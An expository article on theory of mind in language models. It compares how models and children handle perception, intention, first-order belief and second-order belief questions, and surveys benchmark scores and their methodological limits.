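# Second-Order Theory of Mind in Language Models: Why Belief Attribution Is the Hardest Component

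## What perception, intention and belief questions ask

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people see, want, intend, know and believe. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone watches a woman search through her purse and concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Modern research began in 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and psychologists then developed many tests for young children. Researchers now give versions of those tests to language models and to multimodal models, which take in images or video as well as text.

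Several studies report that models can tell who saw an event and what someone intends, but fail on questions about belief, especially about what one person thinks another person thinks. Other studies find a different ranking. Interpreting these rankings requires knowing what each kind of question demands, and one short story is enough to compare the questions.

### One story, five questions

Ann and Ben put a key in a drawer. Ann leaves the room. Ben moves the key to a box, and Ann watches him through a window without his noticing. Then they both go away. Carl comes in alone and moves the key to a shelf.

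| Question | What it asks about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the key? | Reality | On the shelf |
| Who saw the move to the box? | Perception | Ann and Ben |
| Why did Ben move the key? | Intention | Probably to hide it from Ann |
| Where does Ann think the key is? | First-order belief | In the box |
| Where does Ben think Ann thinks the key is? | Second-order belief | In the drawer |

A first-order belief is what a person believes about the world. Ann's is also a false belief, meaning it doesn't match the facts of the story, because she doesn't know about Carl. A second-order belief is what a person believes about another person's belief. For example, Ben thinks Ann still believes the object is in the drawer, because he doesn't know about the window.

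The last question has one right answer and two informative wrong ones. "Shelf" is a reality error: the respondent gives the true state of the world in place of a belief. "Box" is a shallower-belief error: the respondent gives the answer to a question with fewer layers, such as the question of what Ann herself thinks. Someone who answers "box" has already set the real location aside and taken up a character's view, and has stopped one layer short. (The box is also where Ben himself thinks the key is, since he missed Carl's move too. The story therefore cannot show whether such a respondent lost track of Ben or of Ann.)

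Carl's move separates the two errors. Without it, the key would end up in the box, "box" would be both the truth and Ann's belief, and a wrong answer would reveal little about its cause. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, tested 72 children aged five and six with a story of this design. Murat puts chocolate in a drawer, his sister Ayla moves it to a toy box, Murat secretly sees her do it through a window, and their mother later moves it to the TV stand. Asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, 17% of the children gave the right answer, the drawer. Of the wrong answers, 65% matched Murat's own belief and 29% matched reality; in the other 6%, the child gave no answer. These proportions vary between studies. Arslan and colleagues cite one study of 35 American children, mostly around seven, in which 32% of answers matched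 the character's own belief and none gave the real location, and a preliminary result from five- and six-year-olds in which reality answers led by 60% to about 20%. Models' errors are worth sorting the same way, because repeatedly answering "shelf", the real location, is a different problem from repeatedly answering "box", Ann's own belief.

The intention question differs because nobody in the story states Ben's reason. A reader infers it from the fact that he acted after Ann left the room, relying mostly on general knowledge of how people behave. Ben's plan makes sense only if he expects Ann to keep believing the object is in the drawer, but a respondent can answer "to hide it" without working that out. General knowledge helps much less with the belief questions, whose answers depend on who was where at each moment.

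Mental states other than beliefs can also nest. "Does Ben think Ann saw the move?" is a nested question about perception (he does not), and "What does Ann think Ben was trying to do?" is a nested question about intention. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* gives an example with knowledge, in which a man thinks that Jack believes that Jessica knows there is a newspaper on the table. Hayashi, reviewing the research in Japanese, includes desires too. "Who saw the move?" and "Where does Ben think Ann thinks the key is?" differ in both the kind of mental state and the number of layers, so a model that scores worse on the second may have trouble with either. Adults also find questions harder as layers are added.

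Researchers count the layers differently, as Hayashi warns. The usual count includes only the mental states that the respondent must attribute to the characters, which makes the question about Ben and Ann second-order. MoToMQA, a test for models, also counts the respondent. You, Wang and colleagues (2026) recounted its statements in *Beyond Belief Nesting* and found that those at levels five and six have only three or four layers by the usual count. A question can also name more layers than the story requires the respondent to distinguish.

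### The tests for children

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief test in 1983. Their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, describes two sketches presented to children aged three to nine. In each, the main character put an object somewhere and left, and the object was moved while he was away. The children then had to show where he would look for it when he returned. None of the three- to four-year-olds got both sketches right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. When children aged four to six answered wrongly, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about 20% of cases, so poor memory was not the main cause of their errors.

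Wimmer and Perner then continued the sketches. The character now wanted either to deceive a rival about the object's location or to inform a friend. Children who had understood his false belief correctly predicted 85% of the time that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one, where the object really was. So children who understood what he believed could usually work out how he would act on an intention.

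The younger children's mistake is called the reality error, and psychologists still disagree about its cause. Arslan and colleagues describe two explanations. One is that three-year-olds do not yet distinguish beliefs from reality. The other is that they do, but the real location is so salient that they fail to suppress it when they answer.

Perner and Wimmer published the second-order test in 1985, and *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* (Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya, 2015) summarises its story. John and Mary see an ice-cream truck in the park and then separate. Each later learns that the truck has gone to the church, but neither knows that the other has heard. The child must say where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, and where John thinks Mary thinks the truck is. The correct answer to both is the park. This story has no Carl, so "church" could be an error of either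 kind.

Children typically pass such tests between the ages of five and seven, a year or more after the first-order ones. Blackburn and colleagues describe two explanations for the delay. One is that children have to discover that beliefs can be about other beliefs. The other is that the tests are more demanding, with longer stories, harder sentences and more to hold in memory. A simplified story about a puppy produced the smallest age gap reported until then. Its designers took this as evidence for the second explanation, but the question remained open.

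Second-order belief comes at the end of a longer sequence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the order that Henry Wellman and David Liu found in 2004. Studies of hundreds of North American and European preschoolers support it. Children first grasp that people can want different things, then that people can hold different beliefs about the same situation, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact. They then pass tests of false belief, and later tests of hidden emotion. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand ignorance before differing beliefs. In both orders, children understand that beliefs can differ before they can attribute a belief they know to be wrong.

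Simpler abilities appear much earlier, and one-year-olds already distinguish intentional from accidental actions. Some researchers have claimed that infants also understand false beliefs, but the findings conflict, and most still think this understanding develops in the preschool years. A language model does not acquire its abilities in the order a child does, so the sequence in children is at most a reason to check whether models show the same order of difficulty.

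### Seven kinds of mental state, and two meanings of "perception"

Most recent tests of models take their categories from *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020). The review covered 830 studies, found 220 distinct measures for children under six, and sorted what the measures tested into seven categories: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts, knowledge, beliefs, and the understanding of non-literal communication such as sarcasm and white lies. The resulting scheme, Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS), divides these categories into 39 narrower abilities, including second-order belief. About 76% of the studies tested beliefs, 12% percepts and 4% intentions, so psychologists had refined belief tests far more than intention tests before anyone adapted either for models.

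Research on models uses "perception" in two senses, which ATOMS helps to separate. Perception inference means knowing who witnessed an event, and the question of who saw the move to the box tests it. Viewpoint taking means working out how a scene looks from where another person stands. The key story does not require viewpoint taking, because the text states that Ann watched and the reader does not have to imagine the room through the window. In Beaudoin and colleagues' categories, understanding that a person who did not see or hear something may not know it falls under knowledge, while adopting another person's visual perspective falls under percepts.

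*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of illustrated stories for testing multimodal models, includes a picture that tests viewpoint taking. A tree bears a small, a medium and a big apple, and leaves block Grandpa's view of the big one. A child asks him for the big apple, and the respondent is asked which one he will pick. The respondent first has to work out which apples Grandpa can see, and a mistake here would make the later inferences wrong. The respondent then has to infer that Grandpa believes the medium apple is the biggest, and conclude that he will take "the big apple" to mean the medium one.

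Both abilities help in working out what someone believes, but in different ways. In the story about the key, the hard part comes after the perception question. Someone who knows that Ann saw the move to the box and missed the move to the shelf must still conclude that she thinks the key is in the box, a step called perception-to-belief inference. With the apples, much of the difficulty is in working out the geometry. So when one study finds models good at perception and another finds them bad at it, the first thing to check is which ability each study tested. The "Percept" category in *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of multiple-choice questions, is about taking another's viewpoint.

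The category labels are approximate because most of the stories involve more than one mental state, and Chen and colleagues file each story under the dominant one.

### How researchers test models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. Most theory of mind benchmarks consist of written stories or dialogues, though some add pictures and a few use video. In *CoMMET*, 399 of the 591 stories contain everything the model needs in the text, while questions about the other 192 cannot be answered without the pictures. Researchers can therefore distinguish difficulty interpreting images from difficulty reasoning about mental states.

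Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the score from blind guessing depends on the number of options. Among the benchmarks that You and colleagues list, one uses true-or-false statements, where guessing gives 50%, another offers four options (25%) and a third offers fifteen (about 7%). Models can also favour an option for its position in the list. Tong and colleagues guard against this by asking each question five times with the options in different orders and averaging the results. Open answers avoid both problems but need grading. Chen and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the grader after finding that it agreed closely with human experts.

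A model's score also depends on how it is prompted, so a score from one setting is weak evidence of how the same model would do in another. In direct prompting, the researcher asks for an answer without telling the model to reason first and without extended thinking. In chain-of-thought prompting, the researcher tells an ordinary model to reason step by step. In reasoning mode, the model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. Tong and colleagues asked for the option letter alone, while You and colleagues tried all three settings and found that extended thinking improved the models' answers.

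The scoring method alone can change a ranking. Single-question scoring gives credit for each right answer, while whole-story scoring, which Chen and colleagues use, gives credit only if the model answers every question about a story correctly. Their example of a second-order story, about a boy who changes his mind about a toy out of his mother's hearing, has five questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it would pass this story 59% of the time, but a two-question story 81% of the time. Stories with more questions therefore look harder even when their individual questions are not. Whole-story scoring stops a lucky guess from passing as understanding, and child psychologists do something similar. In *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise*, children earned the point for second-order belief only if they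 also answered the memory questions correctly.

Nearly all of these tests check only the answers to particular questions. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to write out every character's relevant beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In the paper's example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box and still get wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. A benchmark that asked only where Bob will look would miss that error.

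## How models score on perception, intention and belief

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on household robots, states that vision-language models, which take in images or video and produce text, "excel at perception but remain largely reactive". On this view, a model can describe a scene but cannot work out what the people in it believe, want or intend. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested came close to human accuracy in identifying people's goals but fell well short of it on their beliefs. Together, the two papers suggest that perception is easiest for models, followed by intention and then belief. Attributing a belief about someone else's belief should then be harder still.

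The published scores support the last step of that order much better than the earlier ones.

### What the robot study measured

Zhang and colleagues staged 590 scenes in two household simulators. In one, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves, David moves it to the refrigerator, and Alice comes back and walks around. The model plays a robot that has watched all this. It writes down what happened, then the beliefs, desires and intentions involved, and finally a decision and a list of actions. A good answer under "belief" says that Alice thinks the apple is on the table when it is really in the refrigerator. (Zhang and colleagues call this second-order belief, because the robot has a belief about Alice's belief. By the usual count it is first-order, since the robot is the respondent.)

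The scores measure how closely a model's text resembles a reference answer, on a scale up to 100. On one of the two similarity measures, GPT-4o scored 48.4 for perception, 39.5 for belief and 29.6 for intention, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.4, 36.8 and 30.3. Both models scored highest on perception, but they scored higher on belief than on intention. On the other measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on perception (24.6) than on belief (32.0).

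Similarity is a poor measure of accuracy here, because "Alice thinks the apple is on the table" and "Alice thinks the apple is in the refrigerator" are nearly the same sentence, but only one is right. Wording may also vary more in some layers than in others. Nine trained people who did the same task also scored higher on belief (61.8) than on intention (52.9). They outscored GPT-4o by similar margins on both, 22 and 23 points. The results include no human score for perception, so they don't show whether the models perceive as well as people do.

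Zhang and colleagues' notes on the errors give a reason to doubt that belief attribution is the hardest component. The models often described clothing and furniture but left out who moved where and in what order, which a viewer needs to know to spot a false belief. If someone searched a kitchen for an item that another person had taken, a model might report that the person was cleaning up. That is a mistake in describing the scene, made before the model attributes any belief. When the scenes came with written dialogue, open-source models improved markedly and sometimes beat the human participants.

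### Perception comes first in one test and last in another

In results from January 2026, Tong and colleagues found that perception was the weakest category across 22 models, including GPT-5.1, tested on 46 tasks. Scores for emotion, desire and non-literal language were mostly between 80% and 95%, while the median for perception was about 20%. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A score below that suggests that the models consistently made the same mistake. The human annotators almost always agreed on the answers.

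Both tasks in that category test viewpoint taking from a written description of a scene. The model has to reconstruct the layout from a paragraph and then work out how it looks from another position. Zhang and colleagues scored models on describing a video, which requires neither step. A model could be good at one kind of task and bad at the other, so the two results do not conflict.

Tong and colleagues' collection also includes a task closer to the question of who saw the key move. It tests whether the respondent understands that people know what they have seen but may not know what they missed. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on this task and 96% on one about hidden emotions, which children master years later than the first. The models answered without reasoning first, so GPT-5.1 might score higher if it could work through the story before answering.

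In Chen and colleagues' illustrated stories, whether perception or belief scores are higher depends on the model. When the text contained everything needed to answer, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 85.7% of the perception stories and 98.1% of the belief stories, while GPT-5.4 passed 100% and 96.2%. There are only 21 such perception stories, so the gap between the two models there is three stories. On perception stories that require the pictures, Claude's score fell to 60.9% and GPT-5.4's to 53.6%, while human volunteers scored 68.8%. Some of the picture questions involve little mind reading, such as one in which Leo wants the rubber duck with sunglasses and the respondent has to say where in the row it sits.

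None of these perception scores settles whether models can say who witnessed an event, which a separate test, Percept-ToMi, asks directly.

### Intention and first-order belief change places

Li and colleagues built their test from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings of everyday activities. Each video stops partway through, and the respondent picks the camera wearer's goal, current belief and next actions from a list. Someone assembling a computer, for example, might believe that it needs more components. The test has about 350 questions each on goals, beliefs and actions.

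Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Only ToM*, read the individual scores off the original charts. GPT-4-Turbo, shown 20 frames from the last 30 seconds of video, got 87% on goals, 53% on beliefs and 44% on next actions. Four people who answered a subset of the questions got 88%, 72% and 78%. Goal questions had three options and belief questions had four, which raises the goal scores slightly, but this does not explain the gap between goal and belief scores. On a scale where guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100, GPT-4-Turbo gets 81 on goals and 37 on beliefs, while the human scores are 82 and 63.

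Newer models also score lower on beliefs than on goals. Liu and colleagues gave models 24 frames spread over the whole clip, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.0% on goals and 46.7% on beliefs. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 51.3% on beliefs. That is higher than the 45% GPT-4-Turbo scored with frames from the whole clip, but far below the human score of 72%.

At least part of the difference comes from how the wrong answers were written. GPT-4-Turbo wrote all the options from human narrations of the videos. For the goal questions it invented other plausible goals, but for the belief questions the wrong beliefs had to suit someone pursuing the *true* goal. A respondent who has worked out that the camera wearer is bundling wheat can therefore answer the goal question, but may be no closer to answering the belief question, because its options differ in their details. In Li and colleagues' example,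 someone who has already checked a lawn mower's oil tank would not believe that the oil is low. Li and colleagues suggest that this specificity makes the questions hard. The action questions, whose wrong answers GPT-4-Turbo produced the same way, were about as hard for the models, although their options list only physical actions. The test therefore shows that models struggle with fine detail about a person's progress through a task, and is weaker evidence about beliefs in particular.

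Chen and colleagues found the reverse order. All seven of their models did better on belief stories than on intention stories, with or without illustrations. On text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 98.1% on belief and 90.5% on intention, GPT-5.4 scored 96.2% and 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 93.3% and 42.9%. The volunteers also did better on belief, scoring 84.4% compared with 66.7% on intention.

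The design of the test explains this order. Respondents answer in their own words, and some volunteers got no credit for intention stories because their answers were too brief. One volunteer understood a boy's intention and explained that he wanted to show his drawing, but did not add that the drawing was in the yellow folder.

Intention scores fell much further on the stories that require pictures: 26.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, 24.4% for GPT-5.4 and 40.0% for the volunteers. Chen and colleagues give an example similar to the apple story. A girl asks her father to pack the big cookie as a snack, but he cannot see the biggest one. Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted that he would pack the biggest. When told that he packed the medium one and asked why, they answered that the big one might be too large for a snack. This explanation is a sensible account of what the father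 wanted but ignores what he could see, so a low intention score on such stories partly reflects errors in viewpoint taking.

The same model can score higher on goals than on beliefs in one test and lower in another. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on two sets of videos. On Li and colleagues' questions, it scored 86.9% for goals and 35.6% for beliefs. On MMToM-QA, a set of simulated household scenes, it scored 29.3% for goals and 47.0% for beliefs. MMToM-QA's questions have two options, so both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, and the higher belief score is not evidence of skill. However, the model's high score for goals on the first set did not carry over to the second.

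### Second-order belief scores lower in most tests

Chen and colleagues report the sharpest drop in scores. Given text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 98.1% of the belief stories but only 57.1% of the second-order stories, which combine belief with desire. GPT-5.4 fell from 96.2% to 47.6%, and the other five models also did far worse on the second-order stories.

The percentages imply that this category has 21 stories, of which Opus 4.7 passed 12. With so few stories, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 76%, which is still far below 98.1%. When illustrations were added, Opus 4.7 passed only six stories (28.6%), while GPT-5.4 improved from 10 to 12 (57.1%), so the illustrations had no consistent effect.

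People scored even lower. Of the eight volunteers, four saw pictures with every story and four saw them only where the text was incomplete. Each group passed 25% of its second-order stories, or two attempts in eight, so Opus 4.7's 57.1% cannot be called worse than human. One volunteer was unsure whether the mother had bought the robot, although the story says so. Chen and colleagues blame overthinking and careless reading, and they treat the human scores as a reference point rather than an upper limit. Adults surely understand that a boy can be wrong about what his mother heard, so the 25% reflects the strictness of the test more than their understanding.

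Story length cannot explain the whole drop on second-order stories. The sample second-order story has five questions, which can make it harder to pass under whole-story scoring. But even if each belief story had only one question, Opus 4.7 would be answering 98.1% of single questions correctly. At that rate, it would pass a five-question story about 91% of the time.

Having to explain answers may also contribute to the drop. The moral reasoning stories also require explanations, and one has seven questions. In that story, a boy hides a sticker, and the respondent must give the first-order explanation that the teacher is not lying when she blames the wind, because she does not know the boy has it. Opus 4.7 passed 90.5% of the moral reasoning stories, so neither length nor having to explain seems to be its main problem. GPT-5.4 passed 69.0%, so these demands may account for more of its drop.

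Most of the errors in the second-order stories occur on the last question, where the respondent must explain why a character is surprised. In the sample story, Leo shouts to his mother that he now wants the blue robot instead of the red race car, but she does not hear. The cars are sold out, so she buys him a robot and apologises that the store had none of the toy he asked for. Leo opens the bag and is surprised to find the robot. He thought she had heard him, so he took her apology to mean that the robots were sold out. The most common wrong answer is that Leo believed his mother did not know he had changed his mind.

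That answer is a shallower-belief error. It gives what the mother actually thinks instead of what Leo thinks she thinks. The error is unlikely to come from ignorance of the mother's belief, because after the first question the models read that she still thinks Leo wants the car, whether or not they answered correctly. The story would not reveal a reality error. Leo wants the robot and thinks his mother knows he does, so a model that only reported what he wants would give the right answer without following either layer of belief.

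Grading adds some noise. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, chosen from three candidates. The candidates disagreed on 89 answers to "why" questions, and Gemini agreed with human experts on 82% of them. These answers were a small share of the total, but the results on most second-order stories depend on "why" questions.

Tong and colleagues used multiple choice and gave credit for single questions, and they found a smaller drop. Averaged over the models, accuracy was about 15 points lower on second-order false belief than on first-order tasks. Two human annotators, working separately, chose the same answer to 96% of the first-order questions about an object's location but to only 72% of the second-order ones, so some of the second-order stories were probably ambiguous or hard for anyone to follow. The drop is also small compared with the variation within the desire category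 alone, where average scores ranged from about 60% on one task to about 95% on another.

The difficulty seems to disappear on short, controlled sentences. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models prompts like this one: Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is actually red, and Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is what colour? The answer is blue. They shuffled the clauses so that models could not succeed by repeating the last colour mentioned. Larger and frontier models made no errors. Among smaller models, success depended on both size and instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models passed from about seven billion parameters upwards, while models without that training gave the true colour instead at every size up to 32 billion. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen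 model scored 9% without instruction tuning and 94% with it.

Steele and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and one reason for caution is that Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on a second version of the test. It scored 88% on the sentences about colours, but between 57% and 65% on the second version, about an object that someone moves. Its answers there depended heavily on which location came first in the text.

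A more basic limit is that these sentences can't show whether a model tracks Anna's belief, because blue is both what Anna thinks Ben thinks and what Ben thinks. A model that ignored Anna would still get full marks. The sentences therefore detect reality errors but not shallower-belief errors, and You and colleagues found a similar weakness in many published higher-order questions. This makes the perfect scores easier to reconcile with the failures on Chen and colleagues' stories. Frontier models no longer confuse a simple stated belief with the truth, but when two people's beliefs differ in a story, they can still report the wrong person's.

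Two other results fit this pattern less well. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) measured how often models could plan actions that would give characters particular beliefs. On its false-belief tasks, older models succeeded less often when the goal was a second-order belief, while newer models did about equally well on both orders. *WildToM*, an unfinished draft about videos of real social interactions, reports a small second-order drop for belief and a large one for intention. This would be an important exception if the finished work confirms it.

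### The scores side by side

The scores below are percentages of correct answers, with two exceptions. Scores for Chen and colleagues are percentages of stories passed, and the row for Zhang and colleagues gives text similarity. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

| Study | Respondent | Perception | Intention or goal | First-order belief | Second-order belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
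| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, text only | 85.7 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 57.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, with images | 90.5 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 28.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.4, text only | 100 | 76.2 | 96.2 | 47.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.4, with images | 95.2 | 85.7 | 96.2 | 57.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Volunteers, text only | 87.5 | 66.7 | 84.4 | 25.0 |
| Tong and colleagues | 22 models | about 20 (median) | – | – | about 15 points below first-order |
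| Li and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, video | – | 87 | 53 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Four people, video | – | 88 | 72 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, video | – | 86.0 | 46.7 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, images (similarity) | 48.4 | 29.6 | 39.5 | – |
| Steele and colleagues | Frontier models, short sentences | – | – | – | 100 |

Comparisons are safest within a row, since the tests differ in almost everything else. *Jev-ToM* (2026) makes the related point that a theory of mind score depends on how the task is built and how many perspectives it involves. Comparisons within rows don't support a fixed order of perception, intention and first-order belief, because each scores lowest in at least one row. The best models score close to perfect on first-order belief when the story is in writing. It looks hard mainly in video, where the respondent must also pick out small details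 of what someone has done.

The evidence for a drop from first-order to second-order belief is stronger, because the drop appears in both Chen and colleagues' stories and Tong and colleagues' questions, which were scored by different rules. The size of the drop is much less certain. The largest figure comes from 21 stories that people also found hard. Of the tests that show no drop among strong models, some are easy to pass without following both layers of belief, and the others involve planning actions instead of answering questions.

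Only Chen and colleagues tested the newest models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The newest models Tong and colleagues tested are from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1. The newest model with first-person video scores is Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and the newest in the robot study is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. Scores on written first-order questions had little room left to improve, so the second-order scores are the most likely to be out of date.

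## First explanation: models know who saw what but do not derive beliefs from it

In the story about the key, a reader first notes which moves Ann saw (perception inference) and then works out where she thinks the key is (perception-to-belief inference). Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested the two steps separately and concluded that models are good at perception inference but poor at perception-to-belief inference. If they are right, a model can correctly identify who saw each move and still get Ann's belief wrong.

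### Testing the two steps separately

Jung and colleagues adapted two existing tests, ToMi and FANToM. ToMi consists of short template stories in which people enter and leave rooms and someone may move an object. In one story, Ella and Lucas see boots in a cellar cupboard, Lucas leaves, and Ella moves the boots to a pantry. Jung and colleagues took 600 story-question pairs from ToMi, half with questions about second-order beliefs, and recorded who perceived the event in each sentence. FANToM consists of group conversations that people join and leave, and for these Jung and colleagues recorded who heard each remark. They called the new versions Percept-ToMi and Percept-FANToM.

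To test perception inference, they asked models to name everyone who perceived each event or remark in a text. Eight models of the time averaged 78.1% on the stories and 92.6% on the conversations. To test perception-to-belief inference, they listed the correct names next to each sentence and then asked the belief question. A model whose only problem was working out who perceived what should then have answered well.

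Most did not. These are the scores, in percent, on the ToMi stories in which a character has missed something:

| Model | Naming who perceived each event | Belief, from the story alone | Belief, with the names supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5 | 23.7 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 90.4 | 86.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8 | 29.0 | 72.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6 | 27.7 | 38.4 |
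| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 73.3 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 32.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 |

Supplying the names raised the average belief score by less than two points, to 52%. The same models, also given the names, averaged 83% on stories where nobody missed anything. Claude 3 Sonnet supports this explanation most clearly. It named the perceivers correctly for 89% of events, but answered only 38% of the belief questions correctly even when given perfect information about who saw what.

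The average combines large changes in opposite directions. Claude 3 Haiku's score rose 43 points with the names, and Llama-3's fell 48. Llama-3 was very likely able to make the inference, since it had answered 80% of the questions correctly from the story alone. In the stories where nobody missed anything, the real location was the right answer, and the names raised Llama-3's score from 45% to 81%. The names seem to have pushed it towards answering with the real location, whatever the character had seen.

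The prompts also made the first step easier than the second. The perception prompt stated the rule that characters perceive everything that happens where they are and nothing that happens elsewhere. The belief prompt gave no rule for inferring beliefs from perceptions and asked for a one-sentence answer without explanation. When Jung and colleagues instead gave Claude 3 Sonnet the plain story and told it to think step by step, its score on false beliefs rose from 28% to 88%, although its score on true beliefs fell from 89% to 61%. The model could therefore often infer beliefs from perceptions, but it did not do so when it answered directly.

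The results from the conversations are more dramatic but harder to interpret. On false beliefs, no model passed more than 4.5% of the question sets, even when given the listeners' names. But to pass a set, a model had to answer all five kinds of question correctly, and four of the five are about who knows a fact, not what someone believes. The 92.6% for perception was scored remark by remark. This difference in scoring could account for most of the gap between 92.6% and 4.5%, so the ToMi results are the better evidence.

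### Weak inhibition as the cause

Jung and colleagues suggest that models are weak at inhibitory control, psychologists' term for ignoring irrelevant information while pursuing a goal. Some psychologists explain three-year-olds' reality errors in the same way. In the story about the key, Carl moves the key to the shelf while Ann is absent. A model may correctly answer that only Carl saw this. But the shelf is the key's true location and the last one mentioned, so a model that fails to ignore it will make a reality error and give it as the answer when asked what Ann thinks.

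The lowest scores in the table fit this account. Guessing between two containers gives about 50%, so Gemini 1.0 Pro's 10% suggests that it consistently chose the wrong container, which in these stories is the one that really holds the object. Jung and colleagues found that when they deleted everything the character had not perceived, as their PercepToM method does, all five models they tried answered at least 97% of the false-belief questions correctly.

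Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, object that deleting a sentence is not the same as inhibiting it. They compare it to the Stroop test, in which people see a word such as "blue" printed in red and have to name the ink colour. Covering up the word would make this easy, but the task would no longer test self-control. The deletion result shows that the unseen events cause the errors, but not whether a model can learn to disregard them.

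Jeon and Lee kept every event in the Percept-ToMi stories and marked the ones a character had missed with a phrase such as "Liam does not know that". Scores on false-belief questions rose substantially, and scores on true-belief questions did not fall. Jeon and Lee conclude that models can disregard an event when the text explicitly signals that the character is unaware of it.

It seems at least as plausible that the models failed to infer that someone who did not see an event does not know about it, and had no particular trouble ignoring a distracting fact. With Jung and colleagues' lists, the model has to notice that Liam's name is missing and conclude that he does not know about the event. The added phrase states that conclusion. Both readings place the difficulty between perception and belief, so both support the broader view, but they differ on what would help. If inhibition is the problem,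 a model should improve when the real location is less prominent in the text, even if the text does not state who is unaware.

Jeon and Lee's error analysis is less favourable to this explanation. They also wrote a prompt that asks the model to work out for itself what the character does and does not know, and examined 50 ToMi questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo still got wrong. In 80% of them, the model had misjudged the character's perspective, for example by confusing the order in which people left and objects moved. These are mistakes about who knew what, which is supposed to be the easy step under this explanation.

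The simplest form of the gap has since closed. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* cites the gap as a documented bottleneck, but also tests models on short texts about which of two painters a character could see. Models with seven billion parameters reliably inferred the character's belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Models with three billion parameters failed. The gap may persist in vision-language models. *CARD* (2026) reports that their answers about knowledge follow what a person could see, while their answers about belief follow the true state of the world. For text, evidence that this explanation still applies to strong models would have to come from longer and more natural material.

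### Models write out every character's beliefs

The broadest recent evidence of this kind comes from OmniToM, a test by Bawatneh and colleagues that covers 895 short stories. Its answer key contains 22,343 statements, of which about a third are facts of the story and the rest are characters' beliefs. In the first stage, the model reads a story and lists its facts and every character's relevant beliefs. In the second, it receives the correct list and labels each statement in seven ways, including whether it is true, how the character came to believe it, and whether it is private to one person, shared by some or known to all.

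Bawatneh and colleagues score the first stage with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing and unwarranted statements. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6. It scored 78.5 on facts and 52.9 on first-order beliefs, and the other eight models also scored lower on first-order beliefs than on facts. This is roughly what the view implies, since the models identified what happened more accurately than what each person believed about it.

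Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall accuracy in the second stage, at 86.0%. Errors were concentrated on the label for who has access to the information, where the ten models scored between 56% and 75%. Giving the most common label every time would score 50%. Access was especially hard to label when characters had missed something. GPT-5 labelled it correctly 86% of the time in stories about persuasion but only 58% in false-belief stories.

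This doesn't necessarily contradict Jung and colleagues' finding that models could say who perceived what, because OmniToM tests whether models can say who shares a belief. Everyone in a room may see a man frown while only one of them concludes that he is angry, and that conclusion would be labeled private in OmniToM. A model could name everyone who saw the frown and still get the label wrong. OmniToM therefore supports the claim that models have trouble getting from events to beliefs, but it doesn't confirm that they know who saw what, and some of its examples suggest otherwise. Bawatneh and colleagues found models that answered every ordinary question about a story correctly yet credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while she was away.

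The score of 61.6 is not a direct measure of the share of beliefs that a model understands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, and nobody checked the finished key by hand. On 21 stories with answer keys written by people, Claude scored only 72.9, so a perfect score is not a realistic standard. The score also depends on which model decides whether two statements mean the same thing, and scores rose by 14 to 19 points when Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama-3.3.

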